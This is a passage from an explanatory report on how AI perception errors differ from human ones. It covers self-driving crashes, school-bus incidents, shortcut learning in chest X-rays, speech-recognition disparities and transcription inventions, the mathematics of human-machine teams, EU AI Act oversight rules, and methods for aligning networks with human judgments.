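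Several other failures pass the same test. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, without alerting the operator, because the company worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software was only meant to sound an alert and slow the car gently. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone.

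The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so the risk depends on the safeguards around it. It did not conclude that the software's perception was adequate. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB that, by the company's own estimate, its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

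The evidence about people's beliefs is indirect. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The car gave her no sign that its label for the pedestrian kept changing, and its alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had probably come to trust the car in general, but no evidence shows that she believed it had seen this pedestrian. Herzberg looked over her shoulder towards the car about a second before it hit her, and nobody can know what she assumed about it.

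### Cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras, without radar or lidar. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect that glare or something in the air, such as dust, had impaired its view, or didn't alert the driver until just before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

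Low sun and dust impair people's sight too, and NHTSA doesn't say how far an attentive driver could have seen in each case, so it's unclear whether a person would have spotted the vehicle ahead. The alleged defect, however, concerns whether the system detects when its visibility is poor. A dazzled driver usually knows it and can slow down, even if many don't.

NHTSA has not determined what caused the crashes. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine. By the company's account, then, better detection of this kind might have made no difference in the other six. There is also no crash rate to compare with human driving. NHTSA thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it has asked the company how many miles have been driven with FSD.

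The investigation provides some of the best official evidence that people misjudge what a machine can see. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. This finding is tentative, because NHTSA inferred it from the circumstances of the crashes and was still gathering evidence.

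### Emergency scenes and closed roads

Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

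An attentive driver would surely have noticed the closure, but the other two questions have no answer yet. If FSD was driving, the car's data could show whether it failed to detect the patrol car or detected it and didn't brake. The driver's account, if true, also suggests that he trusted the car to handle any situation. He may not be unusual. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* mentions 43 online videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, though videos can't show how common this is.

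Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also had trouble with closed roads. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA states that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The planned fix was software to detect such zones, which suggests that the cars had not recognised them reliably. Another NHTSA recall notice concerns cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water. Slowing down suggests that the software had detected something ahead, so the mistake may have been in judging the depth or in deciding what to do. The notices do not confirm these explanations.

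### Driverless cars and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Austin, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or begun to stop for the bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. An update released in August had changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and it then sometimes treated the car as being in the way of the bus and moved it on.

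On this account, the cars perceived the bus correctly and the planning software made the mistake, but that doesn't seem to explain every case. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, yet most of the incidents happened after that month, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had worked. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

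Waymo vehicles may also have had trouble recognising school bus signals. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the Austin school district met to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". In an incident on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car requested a person's help with the signals.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, in clear daylight. A Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

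A person at the scene could easily have seen the signals, but the assistant who was supposed to correct the machine gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't specify what pictures the assistant had or how long they looked at them. The car's uncertainty did no harm by itself, because the car was waiting. The wrong answer then sent it past the bus, but nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the assistant replied. Someone who has seen a driverless car stop might reasonably expect it to stay stopped, but there is no evidence that any of the children relied on this.

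The record on human drivers is large but hard to use. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, Waymo's safety chief says that human drivers in Austin used to improperly pass school buses more than 10,000 times a year, and that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses. Waymo had about two dozen violations in roughly the first half of the school year, a pace of nearly 50 for the full year, or about 0.5% of the human total. Its cars had a lower rate than people only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, and Waymo didn't give that share.

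### A child behind a parked car

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows that a driverless car can hit a child even when it sees no worse than a person would. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a girl who was crossing the road between queued vehicles on her way to school, and she had minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that she had just got out of one of those vehicles and was moving fast.

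Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the model is right, the car reacted faster than a person would have, and the questions about misperception don't apply because there was none.

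However, the comparison starts when the child comes into view, with the human driver going at the same speed as the Waymo car. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a queue of cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly. The collision speeds don't measure how well the software anticipates what it can't yet see. NHTSA is therefore examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including when children arrive and leave.

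### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

The best-documented imaging errors come from research, where investigators can test a network repeatedly. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A network could therefore do well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from.

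They scored each network by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random picture with pneumonia above a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5. About 92% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs, ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture and breaks ties at random. Its AUC would be

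$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86.$$

A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources had an AUC of 0.93 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Another network, trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was right more than 99.9% of the time. Maps of the areas that influenced this second network partly highlighted the corners of the X-ray, where technicians place small metal markers to show left and right.

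No radiologist would mistake a metal marker for a sign of pneumonia, but the study didn't have radiologists read the same images, so it provides no human error rate for comparison. It also doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on the markers, only that the network could easily have identified the hospital and did worse where knowing the hospital no longer helped. Nobody treated a patient based on these results, so there was no harm to trace and no bystander was misled.

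In a hospital, it would be hard to notice that a network was getting its diagnoses from a marker in the picture. A doctor who sees the right answer for most patients has little reason to suspect this, and would find out only if the hospital changed its markers or its mix of patients. To find the cause, an investigator would then need the original pictures as well as the diagnoses.

### Unequal errors between groups of speakers

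Researchers have measured error rates in speech recognition far more often than they have traced a particular harm to those errors. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (*Lost in Transcription*, 2026) point out that the gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases. Differences in vocabulary or grammar therefore can't fully explain the gap, which Koenecke and colleagues attributed to how the systems handle sound.

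The researchers used transcripts made by people as the correct text for the interviews, so human listeners could make out the words, at least when they had time to replay them. The study doesn't give an error rate for people who listen once, as a colleague in a meeting would, and some listeners also have trouble with unfamiliar dialects.

Kadoma and colleagues cite interviews with older Black adults who had trouble getting health information from a voice assistant and changed how they spoke to make it work. Speech recognition errors seem to be the direct cause, since the assistant can't correctly answer a question it has misrecognized. These speakers knew that something had gone wrong, but someone reading an automatic transcript of a job interview may not, and could think the applicant gave a garbled answer.

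Koenecke and colleagues tested systems that are now old. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found that newer recognisers did much better on accented speech, but they used different recordings, so their results don't show how much of the racial gap remains. Kadoma and colleagues ran seven current services on four one-minute talks with clean sound. The worst, Google Meet, still had a word error rate of 31%.

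### Invented text and medical notes

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was somewhat higher for people with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer. The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful, for example because they added violence. In one recording, a speaker described a boy about to take an umbrella, and the transcript included an invented statement that he had killed people.

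An attentive listener might have missed a word in such recordings but wouldn't have heard any mention of a killing. These errors occur because, as described earlier, the decoder continues with plausible text when the audio gives it little information. The 1% rate applies to 2023 versions of Whisper and an unusual set of speakers, but Whisper models still inserted many words under strong noise in the tests that de Oliveira and colleagues published in 2026.

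A rate of 1% per recording can also mean a much higher risk over a whole consultation. Suppose a ten-minute consultation consists of 60 ten-second stretches, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an invention. The chance of at least one invention would be $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45%. The risk in real consultations would differ, because inventions are more likely in silences than in clear speech.

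Human checking removes most ordinary errors from medical dictation. Li Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated to a speech recogniser. The software's text had 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist reviewed the text, and to 0.3 in the notes that doctors signed. The transcriptionists could listen to the recording, so these rates don't apply to a clinic where nobody listens to it.

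Newer note-taking software, often called an AI scribe, records a whole consultation and usually uses a speech recogniser to transcribe it and a language model to turn the transcript into a note. If the note lists a drug that the patient doesn't take, the recogniser may have misheard the name of a drug, or the language model may have added the drug to a correct transcript. Only the first error is a difference in hearing. An investigator needs both the recording and the transcript to tell which happened, but the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose tool was based on Whisper, deleted the recordings.

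Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, tested two AI scribes in a randomised trial with doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. The doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies. This is evidence that such errors reach working doctors, but it depends on what the doctors noticed, and they would be most likely to miss a plausible invention. The trial also doesn't separate mishearing from bad summarising, and a fair comparison between the scribes and doctors would need the error rate of notes that doctors write from memory.

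No official investigation seems to have traced a patient's injury to a misheard word in an AI scribe's note. Few clinics compare notes with recordings, so the lack of such a finding is a poor guide to how often these injuries happen.

### How subtitle errors affect the speaker

The clearest evidence that recognition errors alone can cause harm comes from an experiment on a mild harm, in which Kadoma and colleagues tested whether bad subtitles make viewers think less of a speaker. They took one-minute clips from four talks by South Asian men about their businesses, and used an AI voice generator to produce each talk in both an American and an Indian accent. The speaker's appearance, words and timing stayed the same.

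One of the researchers transcribed the talks to make the accurate subtitles. The faulty ones came from Google Meet. For each talk, the researchers used the output from whichever accent had produced more errors, so both accents were shown with the same mistakes. Each of the 207 participants watched one video with accurate subtitles and another with faulty ones, and rated the speaker and the content from 1 to 5.

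| Average rating | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Viewers could hear the talk, and the researchers excluded those who failed a check on whether they had listened. The remaining viewers still rated the speaker as less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were wrong. Because only the subtitles changed, the experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the accidents. The accurate subtitles show that an attentive listener had no trouble understanding the same recordings.

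The size of the effect, about half a point, probably applies only to quite bad subtitles, since the researchers deliberately used the worst of the seven services. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues (2024) found no effect on how viewers judged the speaker or the content. Kadoma and colleagues suggest that their design was more sensitive because it held the speaker's appearance and delivery constant.

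Accent made no significant difference to the ratings. The artificial American accent may have been too weak to test this well, because listeners in a preliminary check heard only a small difference. Even if viewers penalise everyone equally for each faulty subtitle, people whose speech produces more errors will be penalised more overall. This is an inference from the experiment and from studies of unequal error rates, which the experiment didn't test directly.

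It also didn't test what viewers believed. They may have blamed the speaker for the garbled words, or known that the software was at fault and enjoyed the talk less because the subtitles were hard to read. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling half of the viewers beforehand that software had written the subtitles and might have made mistakes. If those viewers' ratings of the speaker fell by less, a wrong belief about the source of the errors would explain part of the harm.

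## Deciding whether a difference matters in a given job

A speech recogniser that drops the word "not" might spoil a student's lecture notes or change a patient's prescription. Both errors look the same in a test of the recogniser, so whether they matter depends on the job. Six questions help to decide:

1. What happens as a result of what the machine perceives? Its output may apply the brakes or send police, or it may only appear on a screen for someone to read.
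2. How often do inputs that people and the machine perceive differently occur there? Published error rates come from other places, so answering this usually takes a sample of the site's own pictures or recordings.
3. What do people nearby assume the machine has perceived, and do they skip a precaution because of it?
4. Can someone notice an error while there is still time to correct it?
5. What does an uncorrected error cost, and who bears the cost? False alarms count as well as misses.
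6. Would anyone gain by causing an error? If so, the answer to question 2 is a poor guide, because an attacker can produce rare inputs on purpose.

Part of this is simple arithmetic. If a system handles $N$ items, gets a share $p$ seriously wrong, and people catch a share $c$ of those errors in time, the number that get through is

$$N\,p\,(1-c).$$

In a hypothetical clinic, software writes 400 notes a week and 1% are seriously wrong. If readers catch half of those 4 bad notes, 2 reach the record each week. Halving the error rate would cut that to 1, and so would raising the share that readers catch to 75%.

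Improving $p$ can also make $c$ worse. If a new version writes fluent guesses where the old one wrote gibberish, the share of bad notes might fall to 0.8% while readers catch only a quarter of them. Then 2.4 bad notes a week would reach the record, more than before. The clinic should also compare these figures with the notes its doctors would otherwise write, which contain mistakes too.

### Live captions in a lecture

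Captions don't set off any action by themselves, but students take notes from them and may use the notes weeks later. At 130 words a minute, an hour's lecture contains 7,800 words, so a word error rate of 5% means about 390 errors. Most would be harmless, but the errors often include technical terms that the students came to learn.

A student who can hear the lecturer will notice many of the errors in the transcript, but a deaf student has only the text. They would notice gibberish, but "this drug crosses the placenta" looks fine even if the lecturer said "never crosses". They usually have time to correct such a mistake before an exam by checking the slides or asking the lecturer, but they can't check a recording as hearing students can.

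Errors usually cause some confusion, and perhaps a lower opinion of the lecturer, as in the subtitle experiment by Kadoma and colleagues. They could do much more harm if a nursing student uses a wrong fact on a ward. Hardly anyone would gain by causing errors deliberately.

The speech recogniser's odd errors in lecture captions matter little to most of the audience but may matter a lot to a student who relies on them. To check whether the captions are good enough for that student, a university should count the wrong terms, numbers and negations in the captions of its own lectures instead of relying on the word error rate.

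### A car that brakes for a pedestrian

Automatic braking software acts on what it detects within a fraction of a second, and nobody reviews the decision first. Suppose the software fails to recognise one in every 1,000 crossing pedestrians, perhaps those carrying something large. A car that meets 20 crossing pedestrians a day would miss one about every 50 days, so its owner might come to trust it completely. A fleet of 5,000 such cars would miss 100 a day. Most of these failures would not cause a collision, but every car has the same weakness because they all run the same network, whereas human drivers differ from one another.

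The driver may assume that the car will brake, and the pedestrian may take a slight slowing as a sign that the car has seen them. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes will probably act too late. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres each second and needs about 13.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the software would normally start braking 20 metres from the pedestrian, and the driver takes one second to realise that it hasn't and to press the pedal, about 6 metres are left for braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

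Needless braking has a cost too, since the car behind may run into the back. Let $F$ be the cost of braking for nothing, $M$ the cost of failing to brake for a person, and $q$ the probability that the shape ahead is a person. Braking is the better choice if $qM > (1-q)F$, which means

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that a shape is a pedestrian exceeds about 0.1%. But a car passes thousands of shapes a day, and it would keep stopping if its network often gave bags and shadows a probability of 1%. Engineers are then tempted to raise the threshold, which makes the car most likely to miss people who look unlike those in the network's training data. Few people would gain by making a car miss a pedestrian, but more might gain by making it stop, for example to rob the passengers.

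A difference in perception therefore matters much more here than in the lecture hall, even if the car has fewer accidents on average than people do. How much it matters also depends on whether the person or the software is the backup. If an attentive driver is in control and the software brakes only when the driver hasn't, its different perception may save a pedestrian the driver missed in the dark.

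### The arithmetic of joint errors

That kind of backup is the reason to welcome different errors, and it would be less useful if the machine perceived more like a person.

Suppose both are wrong on a share $e$ of items. For a given error consistency $\kappa$, the share on which both are wrong is

$$e^2 + \kappa\,e(1-e).$$

The table uses a 10% error rate for each and assumes every item has only two possible answers, so they disagree whenever exactly one is wrong.

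| Kappa | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Final error if 80% of disagreements end correctly | Final error if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 0.17 | 2.5% | 15% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 0.67 | 7% | 6% | 8.2% | 10% |

The figures in the "Both wrong" column are the best the pair could achieve if someone noticed every disagreement and settled it correctly. Settling disagreements by tossing a coin leaves the error rate at 10%, whatever the kappa. If the wrong answer is chosen in more than half of the disagreements, the pair does worse than either would alone. Independent errors increase this harm because they produce more disagreements.

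People often don't notice a disagreement because they read the machine's answer without first forming their own. If people miss half of the disagreements and the machine's answer stands in those cases, the 4.6% for independent errors rises to 7.3%.

In an emergency, there may be no time to discuss a disagreement, but a fixed rule can settle it. A car that brakes if either the driver or the software detects a pedestrian will miss only the pedestrians that both miss, but it will also brake for a false alarm from either. If each has a false-alarm rate of 10% and these errors are independent, the combined rate is 19%. The rule is worth using if misses do far more harm than needless braking.

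### Combining the answers of people and machines

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested how much it helps in practice that people and machines make different errors. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks sorted the same 4,800 images. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the answers in pairs, to learn when a person paired with a network would beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks.

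Their model treats each judge as having a noisy preference for every label. Let $a_H$ and $a_M$ be the average strength of the person's and the machine's preference for the correct label, $\sigma$ the amount of noise, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two judges. The accuracy of the mixed pair rises with

$$r_{HM} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The correlation was about 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people, and 0.71 between two networks. With these values and equal noise, the formula implies that a mixed pair outperforms both two people and two networks only if the machine's preference for correct labels is about 0.8 to 1.4 times as strong as the person's. With no correlation between person and machine, the range would widen to about 0.5 to 2.4. Consistent with this, pairing a person with AlexNet, a weak older network,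 was sometimes worse in the experiment than pairing two people. But a network within the range could be a better partner than a second person even if it was less accurate than a person.

Confidence was useful because it helped the model weigh the person's label against the network's. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model had only the two labels. Adding people's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' probabilities and a correction for each side's typical mistakes raised it to 74.8%.

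The people and networks answered separately, and the model learned how to weigh their answers from pictures with known answers, which a supervisor rarely has. The study therefore shows that the two sets of answers contain useful extra information, but not that a person shown the machine's answer would use it well.

Studies of people who receive advice from a machine can give a misleading impression of teamwork. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies reporting a gain, the machine was more accurate than the people, who could have done better by always copying it. The stricter test is whether the team beats both the person and the machine working alone.

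*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses why teams fail this test. In its mathematical model, advice never makes an ideal decision-maker's choices worse on average, because they give it exactly the weight it deserves. Any loss must therefore come from how people use the advice. For example, a doctor and a network may both react to the same smudge on an X-ray, and the doctor will become too confident if they treat the network's agreement as independent evidence. Even when people weigh it correctly, advice helps less if the machine mostly repeats what they already know, or if they are experts.

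A team also needs to know how far the person's and the machine's errors overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a guaranteed gain is hard to achieve when the overlap is uncertain. For example, if a test with only 100 pictures gives a kappa of 0.17, the true value could be as high as 0.56. If the person and the machine are each wrong on 10% of items, they would both be wrong on 2.5% of items at a kappa of 0.17, but on 6% at 0.56.

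When a person disagrees with a current multimodal model, the model's answer may also give them little help in judging which of them is more likely to be right, because these models rarely answer "unsure". In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people and several models judged whether pictures offered as legal evidence were AI-generated. People answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time. The models did so in 9 of 5,600 answers, or about 0.2%, and all nine came from GPT-5.1.

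### Why unfamiliar errors are harder to foresee

People usually anticipate a colleague's mistakes by imagining the task themselves. They double-check a number read over a bad phone line because they know they might mishear it too. This works less well with a machine because its mistakes overlap less with their own. In the degraded-picture study by Xu and colleagues, the models' accuracy varied more between types of distortion than people's did, so a supervisor who sees a model do well on blurred pictures can't assume it will do well on noisy ones.

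In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, all six people who saw certain pictures named the car, cat or bear correctly and with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks was right. On other pictures, most of the networks were right and nearly all the people were wrong. A supervisor who reviews only the pictures that look difficult would miss the networks' errors in the first group and might overrule their correct answers in the second.

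*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses the term "non-human" for machine errors that defy common sense. In earlier face recognition research that the paper describes, people erred mostly because of poor lighting or awkward angles, while models were more prone to mistake two different people for the same person. A guard who questions the software's matches only when the picture is dark would miss many of these false matches.

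There is little direct evidence on how well people can learn to predict the errors of a system they work with. Zhou and Firestone's participants, for example, had to guess a network's labels without any chance to learn how it behaved. An error can be strange and still easy to learn if it recurs under the same conditions. Errors without an obvious pattern are harder to learn, and a software update can make what staff have learned out of date.

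### Machines that detect what people can't

A difference in perception is most useful when the machine picks up something people can't see at all. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work in which networks predicted a patient's age, sex, high blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina. A doctor can check a prediction of high blood pressure with an arm cuff, so an error needn't do much harm.

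Gichoya and colleagues trained networks for a more troubling task, predicting patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 (guessing gives 0.5) on X-rays from outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using:

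- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- Removing the brightest parts of the picture, such as bone, hardly affected the result.
- One-ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole picture.
- The networks still did well after a filter had removed so much that people could no longer make out any anatomy.

None of these tests identified how the networks predict race. Gichoya and colleagues call this ability an "enormous risk" mainly because a network trained to detect disease could use race without anyone noticing. For example, if doctors in the past missed a disease more often in Black patients, a network trained on their diagnoses could learn to do the same. Earlier research found that chest X-ray networks were more likely to wrongly label Black patients and women as healthy. A radiologist who reviews the image can't see the information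 that may have influenced the network.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, researchers took networks trained to detect disease and retrained only the final stage to predict age, race or sex. This worked, so the features they had learned for detecting disease also contained information about these characteristics. The networks' diagnoses were also unfair across patient groups. But a network can contain information about race without using it for a diagnosis, so the retraining test alone doesn't prove that race caused the unfairness.

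The ability also varies with the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another hospital. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well between hospitals. These predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the groups.

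A hospital therefore can't rely on a doctor's second look to detect this problem, though it could if a network mistook a rib for a tumour. It has to compare the network's misses and false alarms across groups of patients, using diagnoses confirmed in some other way.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these questions for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the version published by the European Commission, requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

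- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

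*Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people. Backup systems are one way to do this. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples.

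Neither article requires a machine to perceive as people do or sets a numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness rules. A reader may be satisfied with a stated accuracy of 90% without knowing which inputs the system gets wrong. An overseer would need to know this too, because Article 14 requires them to understand the system's limits.

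These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, starts them on December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

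Articles 14 and 15 would probably not apply directly to either the lecture captions or the car. Under the 2026 regulation, software meant only for user assistance or convenience has no safety function, and ordinary captioning doesn't seem to be among the listed uses. Under Article 2, only a few other parts of the Act apply to the group of products that includes vehicles. Article 109 instead requires detailed vehicle-safety rules on AI to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, which affects people who work beside industrial robots.

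Even where Article 14 applies, its requirement to explain a system's limits covers only the people assigned to oversee the system. It doesn't require anyone to tell a passer-by what the machine can and can't detect.

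## Reducing the difference or guarding against it

Where a difference in perception matters, engineers can change the model so that it perceives more like a person, or leave it unchanged and limit the harm its errors can cause. Researchers have tested changes to models in detail, but almost entirely on benchmarks. Much of the evidence for safeguards, such as an extra sensor or a saved recording, is indirect.

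### Training on what people find alike

One common patch encoder gives lizards vectors close to those of some plants and fruits, because the pictures share colours, textures or backgrounds. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, retrained networks to group pictures more as people do. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects, and then took three steps:

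1. They adjusted the vectors of a large caption-trained network, the "teacher", so that its choices matched people's. Where people had been divided, the teacher's probabilities had to be divided too.
2. They had the teacher answer the same question about 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between a network's vectors for pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that it pairs those two and leaves out picture $k$ is

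$$\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose a network gives a lizard and a leaf a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the leaf 0. It then picks the dog as the odd one out with a probability of about 67%, and the leaf with about 24%. If the teacher picks the leaf with a probability of 80%, training moves the lizard's vector towards the dog's and away from the leaf's.

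The paper's earlier version, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), includes a table of how often each of seven retrained networks chose the same picture as most people.

| Kind of choice | Before | After | Agreement among people | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% | 61% |
| Within one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% | 61% |
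| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% | 90% |

The retrained networks could exceed the level of agreement among people because the researchers compared them with the majority answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model without this training, already did better than most of the networks had before retraining, so newer systems may gain less from it.

One network did no better within categories than before, and there was no clear gain on ratings of how alike different fruits, vegetables or pieces of furniture are. About half of one network's gain on the original 1,854 objects came from copying a larger network. Its score rose from 35% to 47% when the larger network was unadjusted, and to 60% when the larger network had been adjusted to people's choices.

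On average, the method did not reduce accuracy. When the networks learned from only one labelled example of each category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On six alternative versions of the ImageNet test, it rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and by 5.6 points on natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. The average gain on corrupted pictures was only 1.8 points, and some networks got slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't expect the method to help when the corruption itself causes the error, so it seems unlikely to help much with fog or a dirty lens.

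### Steering a network towards the parts people use

An older method tries to make networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which players revealed the parts of a picture they thought would help a partner name the object. The game produced maps of important regions for almost 200,000 pictures. Players tended to pick parts of the face for animals and the working parts for tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

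A network has a comparable map, which shows how much its answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. The researchers added the mismatch between the two maps to the usual training loss:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert M_i - H_i \rVert.$$

Here $M_i$ and $H_i$ are the network's and people's maps at different levels of detail, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. (The full formula has another term that keeps the weights small.)

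A patch encoder's maps went from 28.7% to 72.6% as similar to people's maps as people's maps were to each other, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by about 4%. Accuracy barely changed for one of the other three networks. The better map scores were expected because the training directly rewarded similar maps. It is more convincing that the networks also became more like people in how they told animals from other things when only parts of the picture were visible, a task they hadn't trained on.

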